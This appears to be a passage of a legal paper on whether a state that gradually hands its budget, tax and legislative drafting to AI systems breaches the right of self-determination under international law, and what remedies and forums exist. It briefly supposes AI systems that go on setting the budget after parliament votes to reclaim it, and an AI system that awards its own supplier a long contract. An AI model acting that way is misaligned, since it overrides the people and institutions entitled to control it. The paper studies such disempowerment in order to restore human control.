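If the claimant establishes a peremptory norm, the court must consider how serious the breach is. The threshold in Article 40 comes from an earlier plan to divide wrongful acts into "international crimes" of states and lesser "delicts". The Commission dropped that division, partly because no criminal law for states had developed. The tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo convicted officials, and nobody treated Germany or Japan as a criminal. International courts also do not award punitive damages against states. The Commission still kept a separate category for the worst breaches, and a judge may hesitate to include an efficient tax system in that category.

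According to the commentary on Article 40, a violation is systematic if a state carries it out in an organised and deliberate way. "Gross" refers to the intensity of the violation or its effects, and describes a flagrant attack on the values that the rule protects. Serious breaches are usually both systematic and gross, but Article 40 requires only one. According to the commentary, a court may judge seriousness by whether the state meant to violate the norm, how many violations there were and how far they reached, and how badly the victims suffered.

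The scale of State R's conduct favours the claimant, because the transfers affect every voter and the whole budget, whereas a single rigged local election would affect one town. The effects are harder to assess. Nobody has died or lost a home, and State R may be able to show that benefits arrive sooner and fewer contracts go to ministers' friends. It would argue that a people with better services has suffered no grave consequence.

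The claimant should answer that self-determination protects a people's choice of government, not the quality of its administration. If good administration could make a loss of control trivial, the right would protect only badly governed peoples. Colonial powers also claimed to govern well, and Resolution 1514 rejected a version of that argument when it said that a people's lack of preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence.

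State R's better argument is that nothing about its conduct was flagrant. Parliament debated each law, newspapers could report it, and courts stayed open. A gradual loss of control almost never looks like an open attack, and "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) suggests that people may fail to resist it for that reason. The claimant has to rely on the words "or its effects" and show that the result is extreme even though the conduct was not flagrant. The best evidence would be a failed attempt to reverse the transfers, such as a vote by 230 of parliament's 300 members, more than three quarters, to take back the budget, after which the AI systems continued to set it.

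"Systematic" raises a different problem, which is what the state must have intended. State R organised its transfers through laws and budgets and passed each law deliberately, but perhaps nobody intended to take control away from the people. If deliberate conduct were enough, almost any legislation would qualify. But the claimant would lose whenever the people lost control without anyone planning it, if the state had to aim at that result.

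On a reasonable reading between these two, a failure is deliberate if the government knows that its course of conduct is removing the people's control and continues anyway. The commentary gives this reading some support, because it treats intent as a factor rather than a condition. It singles out the prohibitions of aggression and genocide as norms that by their nature require an intentional violation on a large scale, and does not mention self-determination there.

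On this reading, the answer depends on what the documents show State R knew, and when. In 2029 State R could plausibly say that it had automated some routine work. But if the national audit office warned in early 2032 that the planned staff cut would leave parliament unable to take the work back, a government that then cut the staff and entrenched the arrangement would have done so knowing the consequence. Without such a warning, the claimant would probably do better to argue that the breach was "gross", even though the court would then have to look past the orderly way State R proceeded.

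### Can the same transfers prove both the breach and its seriousness?

The claimant's alternative plea under Article 15 treats the transfers as a series that makes up the breach. If the claimant also cited the series as proof that the breach is systematic, State R would object that this counts the same facts twice. If every composite breach of a peremptory norm were systematic by definition, the second test in Article 40 would be redundant in such cases.

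No rule prevents a court from using one fact for two purposes. A film of a burglary may show both that a man entered the house and, because he brought the right key, that he had planned it. The Commission accepts this kind of overlap for genocide, where proving the breach already involves proving intention and a large scale. The objection is sound only if the claimant offers no evidence beyond the existence of the series.

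Showing a systematic failure takes evidence of coordination and knowledge, which the claimant does not need to join the transfers into a series. To join them, the claimant shows that later transfers changed the effect of earlier ones, which can happen by accident. For example, one ministry may hand the budget to an AI system while another, unaware of the plan, lets its experienced officials retire. Together the two measures could deprive people of control without being organised or deliberate. The same measures would support a finding of systematic failure if the prime minister's office had ordered both and had read a paper on their combined effect.

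A judge may have to decide how readily to infer coordination from the pattern itself. In 2024, judges of the International Court of Justice disagreed on a similar question about apartheid. *Thematic organisation of the International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion*, by Murphy, Chowdhury and colleagues, collects the relevant passages by subject. Nawaf Salam, then the Court's president, found that the "magnitude and consistency" of Israel's violations made it evident that they were part of an institutionalised regime of oppression. Georg Nolte had serious doubts. He would find the intention that apartheid requires only if it were the only reasonable inference from Israel's conduct, and he thought that an intention to annex territory did not necessarily include an intention to maintain a racially oppressive regime.

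Salam's approach would allow the claimant to argue from the pattern of State R's measures. But Salam drew his inference from many acts that were already violations, whereas State R passed six lawful measures in six years, each with an ordinary explanation. Under Nolte's standard the claimant would fail, because a wish to save money explains most of the measures at least as well as a wish to end popular control. The claimant can argue that this standard is too strict here, because it concerns a special intention that Article 40 does not generally require. A judge would still want strong evidence for such a serious finding.

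The main plea under Article 14 avoids double counting because the breach is keeping the 2033 amendment in force. The earlier transfers are background, so the claimant can use them freely to show knowledge and coordination. But one amendment is not a large number of violations, which weakens the plea. By 2034 the breach would also have lasted only a year, whereas the Palestine opinion treated decades of deprivation as an aggravating fact.

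This affects when the claimant should sue and what it should ask for. An early claim gives the best chance of a practical remedy, but a later one may have better evidence of seriousness. The claimant could first ask for a finding of an ordinary breach and raise seriousness only if State R ignores that finding. Tladi gave weight to the fact that Israel's breaches had continued and worsened after many calls to end them. A government that keeps its amendment after a court has explained why it is unlawful can no longer say that it did not understand its effect.

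### Consent and necessity

Under Article 26, a state cannot excuse any breach of a peremptory norm on grounds such as consent or necessity, even if the breach is neither gross nor systematic. The Commission gives the example that one genocide cannot justify another in response.

Consent can matter at two points. Article 26 applies once there is a breach, and the commentary says that it does not address whether there is one. Under some peremptory norms, consent helps to answer that earlier question. For example, sending troops into another country may be aggression without its government's permission, but may be lawful if that government has validly invited them.

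In Variant B, the referendums bear on the earlier question of whether State R committed a breach. If the voters' approval means that State R respected their right, there is no breach to excuse. If their approval was not free or informed, State R cannot use it as an excuse once the court has found a breach. Consent from friendly governments cannot excuse the breach either, because one state cannot release another from a peremptory obligation.

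In Variant C, State S would similarly argue that State R's government invited the company, much as a government may invite foreign troops. The claimant would have to challenge the invitation by showing that State S influenced it. If State S does dominate State R's people, the contract State R's ministers signed does not excuse that domination.

Necessity would be State R's most natural excuse by 2034. Its lawyers could argue that switching the systems off would be dangerous, without relying on the race with rival states. At the old rate of nine cases a day each, 150 officials can properly check about 340,000 decisions a year, less than 4% of the nine million that people need. Millions of benefit payments might stop. Even though this danger would be real, it could not excuse the breach of a peremptory norm.

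The plea of necessity matters if the claimant fails to prove peremptory status, or wins only under Article 25 of the Covenant. State R's own contribution to the situation would then be the obstacle. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea partly because Hungary had helped bring about the situation it complained of. Under the commentary, a merely incidental contribution does not bar the plea, but State R could hardly call its staff cut incidental. The Covenant's own rule for emergencies that threaten the life of the nation allows only what the emergency strictly requires, and a constitutional amendment with no end date goes much further.

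Even a successful plea would excuse State R only temporarily. Under Article 27 of the ILC Articles, a state must comply again as soon as the excuse no longer applies, and it must comply in part if the danger has passed in part. Suppose State R trains 500 officials in the first year. It would then have 650, who could check almost 1.5 million decisions a year, and necessity would no longer excuse leaving those decisions to the systems. After a second year of training at the same rate, officials could check about 2.6 million. State R could therefore plead necessity while it gradually returned control to officials, but not if it kept the amendment and trained nobody.

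## Who could bring the claim, where, and what it could obtain

In this case, State R's own people have lost control, and the government that normally represents them abroad would be the defendant. The claim therefore has to come from another state, a United Nations body or State R's citizens.

### States that have suffered no injury

If State A's police break into State B's embassy, State B is an "injured state" under Article 42 of the ILC Articles and can claim on its own account. No foreign state is injured in this way when State R's parliament loses control of the budget. Article 48 lets a state that is not injured invoke the breach of an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, or of one that protects the collective interest of a group of states to which it belongs.

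The group rule suits this claim better. If State T, a distant country, has joined the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, it can rely on both Article 1 and Article 25, because the Human Rights Committee said in General Comment 31 (2004) that every party has a legal interest in every other party's performance of its obligations. A state outside the Covenant would have to prove that customary international law protects a people from its own government, which is doubtful.

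In 1966 the ICJ rejected Ethiopia and Liberia's claims over South Africa's rule in what is now Namibia because the two states had no legal interest of their own. The Commission deliberately departed from that judgment in Article 48, and the Court has since moved in the same direction. In 2022 it allowed the Gambia to sue Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya, although the Gambia itself had suffered no harm.

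State T could ask State R to end the breach, promise not to repeat it and make reparation to the people who suffered from it. It could not claim compensation for itself. In its commentary, the Commission concedes that this right to claim reparation for others went beyond settled law in 2001, and that the Articles cannot always determine who may act for a beneficiary that is not a state. State R would certainly ask who told State T what State R's people wanted, and a request signed by 170 members of State R's parliament would be a good answer.

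### Why standing is not jurisdiction

Article 48 gives State T standing, the right to bring the claim. A court also needs jurisdiction, the power to decide the claim, and the ICJ has jurisdiction only over states that have consented.

The difference decided the International Court of Justice's *East Timor (Portugal v. Australia)* (1995). Indonesia's army entered East Timor, a Portuguese colony, in 1975, and Indonesia annexed it the next year. In 1989 Australia and Indonesia agreed to jointly exploit the seabed between Australia and Timor. Indonesia had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so Portugal sued Australia, which had. Portugal argued that Australia had an *erga omnes* duty to respect self-determination, whatever Indonesia had done.

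The Court called Portugal's description of the right "irreproachable", but said that the *erga omnes* character of a norm and consent to jurisdiction "are two different things". It could not judge Australia's treaty without first deciding whether Indonesia was lawfully in East Timor. Because Indonesia was not a party to the case, the Court declined to rule, by fourteen votes to two.

A norm's peremptory status does not establish jurisdiction either. In *Armed Activities* (2006), the Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Rwanda before the International Court of Justice of genocide, among other violations. Rwanda had joined the Genocide Convention but had excluded the Court's jurisdiction under it. The Court held that a dispute about a peremptory norm does not in itself give it jurisdiction. John Dugard, who sat in the case, agreed in an opinion published with the judgment (International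 Court of Justice, 2006) and added that no peremptory norm obliges a state to accept a court's jurisdiction.

State T may therefore have a valid claim but no court that can hear it. It might try to sue the country whose company supplies State R's software for assisting the breach. That claim would probably fail under *East Timor*, because the Court would first have to find that State R, which would not be a party to the case, had broken the law.

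State T's claim has a better chance of being heard in Variant C, in which State S controls the supplier. The International Court of Justice contrasted *East Timor* with a case brought by Nauru, a Pacific island that Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had administered together. Nauru could sue Australia alone because the Court did not have to decide the other two countries' responsibility first. State T should likewise base its claim on State S's own interference in State R's affairs. But State S would reply that State R's government had invited the company. If the Court then had to decide whether State R could lawfully invite it, the *East Timor* problem would arise again.

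Portugal also argued that United Nations resolutions had already settled East Timor's status, so the Court could take them as given. The Court found that these resolutions did not settle enough for it to do so, but it did not rule out the argument in principle. A claim against a supplier's state would therefore be stronger if the Security Council had already decided that State R was in breach.

### Where the claim could go

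| Forum | Who can start | What they must show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ, contentious case | A state | State R's consent and a breach | Binding judgment |
| ICJ, advisory opinion | The UN General Assembly, among other bodies | A legal question | Authoritative opinion that does not bind |
| Human Rights Committee | A person affected, if State R accepts complaints | A violation of that person's rights | Non-binding findings |
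| African Commission | Almost anyone, if State R has joined the African Charter | A violation of individual or peoples' rights | Recommendations |
| African Court | The Commission, and individuals if State R allows it | The same | Binding judgment |

The Genocide Convention, on which the Gambia relied, gives the ICJ jurisdiction over disputes, but the Covenant does not, so State T would need State R's agreement or a declaration in which State R had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. Fewer than half of the UN's members have made such declarations, and many exclude certain subjects or periods. A defendant can also rely on the claimant's exclusions, so State T should check its own declaration before filing. In 1957 Norway defeated a French claim about loans by invoking France's exception for matters that France considered domestic.

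A contentious case takes years to reach judgment, but it allows the Court to issue binding provisional measures in the meantime if there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. The Court could order State R to keep its remaining 150 officials in their posts and preserve the systems' logs. State T would first have to persuade the judges that the rights it asserts are at least plausible.

The General Assembly can request an advisory opinion by majority vote, without State R's consent. Its request on the Chagos Archipelago passed in 2017 by 94 votes to 15, with 65 abstentions. The Court may still decline to answer if a request is really a way of settling a dispute between two states without their consent. Britain raised that objection over Chagos, and the Court replied that the Assembly was seeking help with decolonisation, which is the UN's business. State R is not a colony, so a request that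 named it would be easier to challenge on that ground.

The Assembly could instead ask what international law requires of any state that transfers public powers to AI, much as it asked a general question about climate change. The answer would also be general and might not cover staffing or voting rules, but an opinion can still have practical effects. In 2021 a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal treated the Chagos opinion as settling that the islands belong to Mauritius, so it let a boundary case against the Maldives go ahead.

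State R's citizens could complain to the Human Rights Committee if State R had joined the Covenant's first Optional Protocol, a separate treaty that allows individual complaints. They could not base the complaint on Article 1, which covers self-determination. In *Lubicon Lake Band v. Canada* (1990), Chief Bernard Ominayak complained that oil and gas exploration in Alberta was destroying his people's means of living and denying them self-determination. The Committee answered that individuals can complain only of violations of their own rights, and that self-determination is a right of peoples.

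The Committee considered the same facts under Article 27, which protects minority cultures. It found that historical inequities, together with more recent developments, violated that article "so long as they continue". The decision rules out a complaint under Article 1, but it gives the claimant a useful precedent because the Committee assessed old and new measures together and found a continuing violation without relying on Article 15 of the ILC Articles.

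State R's citizens should rely on Article 25 of the Covenant, which the Committee interprets in light of Article 1. It did so in *Gillot v. France* (2002) when it accepted residence rules for referendums on New Caledonia's future. In *Sanila-Aikio v. Finland* (2018), a Finnish court had added people to the electoral roll of the Sámi Parliament against the parliament's own judgment. The Committee found a violation of Article 25, although the Sámi still had an elected parliament. State R would cite *Marshall v. Canada* (1991), in which the Committee said that the ways citizens take part in public affairs are largely a matter for each country's constitution.

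The complainant must be a victim, so she cannot act simply on behalf of the public. A member of parliament whose motion to take back the budget failed with 170 votes would be a better complainant than an ordinary voter, because she could point to a particular occasion when her office had lost its power. She would normally have to try State R's courts first, unless they could offer no effective remedy. If she won, the Committee would ask State R to provide a remedy and report back, but could not force it to do either.

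The Committee also reviews every party's reports, even if the party has not accepted individual complaints, and it can ask about Article 1 during these reviews. State R's first report would be due within a year of its joining the Covenant in 2030. Before State R cut the staff in 2032, the Committee could therefore ask how the state planned to keep people in control, and civil society groups could suggest questions. The Committee could only make recommendations, but parliament could still act on them by an ordinary vote.

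If State R is an African country, its people have a more direct way to bring a claim. The African Charter protects peoples' rights as well as individual ones, and a person or organisation can complain to the African Commission without being a victim. In *Katangese Peoples' Congress v. Zaire* (1995), the Commission refused to support Katanga's independence, partly because it had no evidence that the people of Katanga were denied participation in government. The Commission thus treated participation as relevant to self-determination, and the claim of State R's people depends on that connection.

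The African Court can give binding judgments, but individuals can go to it directly only if their state has made a special declaration. Few states have made one, and several, including Rwanda and Tanzania, have withdrawn theirs. In 2022 the Court decided a case that Bernard Mornah, a Ghanaian, brought against eight states over the right of Western Sahara's people to self-determination. He lost, but the Court considered an individual's claim about another people's right, which the Human Rights Committee would not have done.

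### Which powers would have to return

Article 30 requires State R to end a continuing breach, and Article 31 requires it to make full reparation for the injury. Article 35 puts restitution first among the forms of reparation and defines it as restoring the situation that existed before the wrongful act.

The date of the breach therefore has a large effect on restitution.

| Successful plea | Breach starts | What restitution would restore |
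|---|---|---|
| Article 14, amendment alone | 2033 | Power to reverse transfers by ordinary vote, but still only 150 officials |
| Article 15 under the Covenant | 2031 | Also parliament's control of the budget and the 4,000 officials |
| Article 15 under custom | 2027 | Also human decisions on tax and benefits, and human drafting of bills |

The claimant's safest plea would thus obtain the least restitution. That restitution would return State R to its position at the start of 2033, when parliament could vote to take powers back but had too few officials to exercise them. This is the best practical reason to keep Article 15 as an alternative plea.

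The claimant can reduce the problem by relying on cessation as far as possible. If a court treats the shortage of trained officials as a continuing omission, State R must end it, whatever the position was in 2033. Article 35 excuses restitution that is materially impossible or would impose a burden out of all proportion to its benefit, but cessation has no proportionality limit. State R could therefore argue that hiring 3,850 officials was a disproportionate burden only if the claimant sought it as restitution.

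A court should order State R to return control to the people, not to abandon AI, because the breach lies in the people's loss of control. They should be left to decide what to do with it. An ordinary majority could again reject the budget and reverse any transfer, and State R would need enough officials to carry out such a decision. Parliament might then keep the tax system because it works well. Full restitution to 2026 would go too far if most people wanted to keep that system.

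State R could restore the voting rules at once, because a vote of 151 members needs no new tax officials. Rebuilding the staff would take years, so a court could set yearly targets and let the government choose how to meet them. Parliament might also need fewer than 4,000 officials if people checked only the difficult cases.

State R may answer that its constitution requires 240 votes to repeal the amendment and that only 225 members support repeal. Article 32 rules out this defence, because a state cannot use its own law to avoid cessation or reparation. The Commission mentions a 1919 dispute in which Germany had to provide for a change to its new constitution to comply with the Treaty of Versailles. But an international court cannot repeal the amendment, so State R would remain in breach if the minority still refused to support repeal.

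Compensation would add little, because Article 36 covers only damage that can be valued in money. Guarantees of non-repetition would be more useful, although Article 30 requires them only where circumstances call for them. A court might accept, as such a guarantee, a law under which every AI delegation lapses after five years unless an ordinary majority renews it. Opponents would then no longer need a majority to end a transfer.

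### What would happen to past AI decisions

By the end of 2033, State R's tax and benefit system would have made about 63 million decisions. If all of them became void, pensioners might have to return their pensions and companies could reopen seven years of tax bills.

A similar problem arose when South Africa continued to govern Namibia after the UN ended its mandate there in 1966. In its 1971 Namibia opinion, the ICJ held that South Africa's presence was illegal and that its official acts for the territory were invalid. But it made an exception for acts such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring them would harm only the inhabitants.

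State R has a stronger case for keeping past decisions than South Africa had, because its government is still the lawful one. Other states should therefore continue to accept its birth certificates, pensions and tax documents, even if an AI system issued them. Laws that parliament voted on would also stand, even though an AI system drafted them. Inside State R, the government would need a law to confirm the ordinary decisions and let people challenge wrong ones. Even if only 1% were wrong, 630,000 cases would need correcting, which would take 150 officials almost two years at nine cases each per day.

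The Namibia exception would not protect everything. Suppose the AI procurement system had awarded its own supplier a thirty-year contract with a cancellation penalty that State R could not afford. Ending the contract would not harm the population as cancelling pensions would, and keeping it would prolong the loss of control. State R should therefore have to renegotiate or end it, though the supplier might be entitled to payment for work done in good faith.

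### What other states and suppliers would have to do

If State R's breach were a serious breach of a peremptory norm, Article 41 would require all other states to cooperate to end it, and not to recognize the resulting situation as lawful or help maintain it. These duties are more likely to apply in Variant C, where the case that the norm is peremptory is stronger.

The duty to cooperate does not specify what measures states must take. They could raise the matter in the General Assembly, offer to train officials, or make new loans conditional on repeal of the amendment. According to the commentary, it was open to question in 2001 whether general international law already contained this duty.

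Non-recognition is easier to apply to territory, where a state can refuse to treat annexed land as part of the country that took it. In State R's case, other governments would continue to recognise the country and its government, but they should not treat the AI's control of the budget as legally settled. For example, a foreign government might lend money on condition that the AI kept control of the budget for twenty years. By making that loan, the foreign government would treat the arrangement as lawful and help to maintain it.

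The question of assistance arises most directly with foreign suppliers. An export guarantee, a service by a government agency or a state loan to buy the system would be an act of the supplier's home state, but a private sale would not. Until there is a serious breach, only Article 16 applies. Under the commentary, the supplier's state must know the circumstances of the wrongful act and intend to facilitate it, and the same obligation must bind both states. An ordinary trade ministry that promotes software exports would rarely have that intention.

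After a serious breach, Article 41 also bars states from helping to maintain its results, and according to the commentary it is hardly conceivable that a state would not know about the breach. In its 2024 Palestine opinion, the ICJ went further and said states must take steps to prevent trade or investment that helps maintain the illegal situation. Under that approach, the home state might have to stop a private company from renewing State R's budget system.

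Not every system should have to be cut off, because if the software that pays pensions stopped overnight, the people whom the duty protects would suffer first. The reasoning in the Namibia opinion supports letting foreign companies keep tax and benefit systems running while officials learn to take over, but those companies' governments should not support new contracts that make the takeover harder. Sharing data and training staff would help to end the breach, even though State R would be receiving foreign assistance.

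### When many governments delegate at once

State R would probably not be the only state to transfer control to AI. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right that governments copy faster rivals, forty countries might make similar transfers in the same decade.

If several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 allows a claimant to invoke the responsibility of each. It would apply if five countries gave their budgets to a joint authority that ran one AI system for all of them. The claimant could bring a claim against any of the five, though an injured state could not recover more than its loss. The article might also apply to Variant C if State R and State S were both responsible for the same decisions.

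If forty governments each adopt their own system, they commit forty separate acts, even if they buy the same software, and none can defend itself by pointing to the others. Article 48 also does not require the complaining state to have a clean record. The ICJ has never held that a claimant with "unclean hands" must lose its case under general international law, though defendants sometimes argue that it should.

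Widespread delegation could still change the customary rule. Peremptory status would protect it from such change, but a court may not accept that the rule has that status in a claim against a people's own government. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the ICJ said that when a state breaks a recognised rule but defends itself by claiming an exception, it confirms the rule. So if governments insist that humans still make the final decisions, as Albania's prime minister has done, they give the claimant some evidence that they feel bound to keep people in charge. The evidence is weak, because a politician may say this to reassure voters without thinking of international law.

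If many states made similar transfers, enforcement would weaken before the law did. Suppose 120 of the UN's 193 members had made them and the other 73 voted to request an advisory opinion. Abstentions do not count, so the request would pass by simple majority in the General Assembly if no more than 72 states voted against it. If the Assembly considered the matter important enough to require a two-thirds majority, 37 votes against would defeat it. The 120 states would have an obvious reason to vote against the request.

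The 73 states could also act outside the UN. They could stop voluntary aid or refuse new technology partnerships, because no rule obliges them to provide either. Suspending a trade treaty would be a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that puts pressure on a state in breach. The ILC Articles expressly allow injured states to take countermeasures, but Article 54 leaves open whether other states may do so. Even lawful pressure would achieve little if the other 120 states traded mainly with one another.

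Complaints by individuals would depend least on other governments. The Human Rights Committee's eighteen members serve as independent experts, and a citizen of State R can complain to the Committee without another state's support. But the Covenant's parties elect the members, and State R can leave the Optional Protocol on three months' notice.
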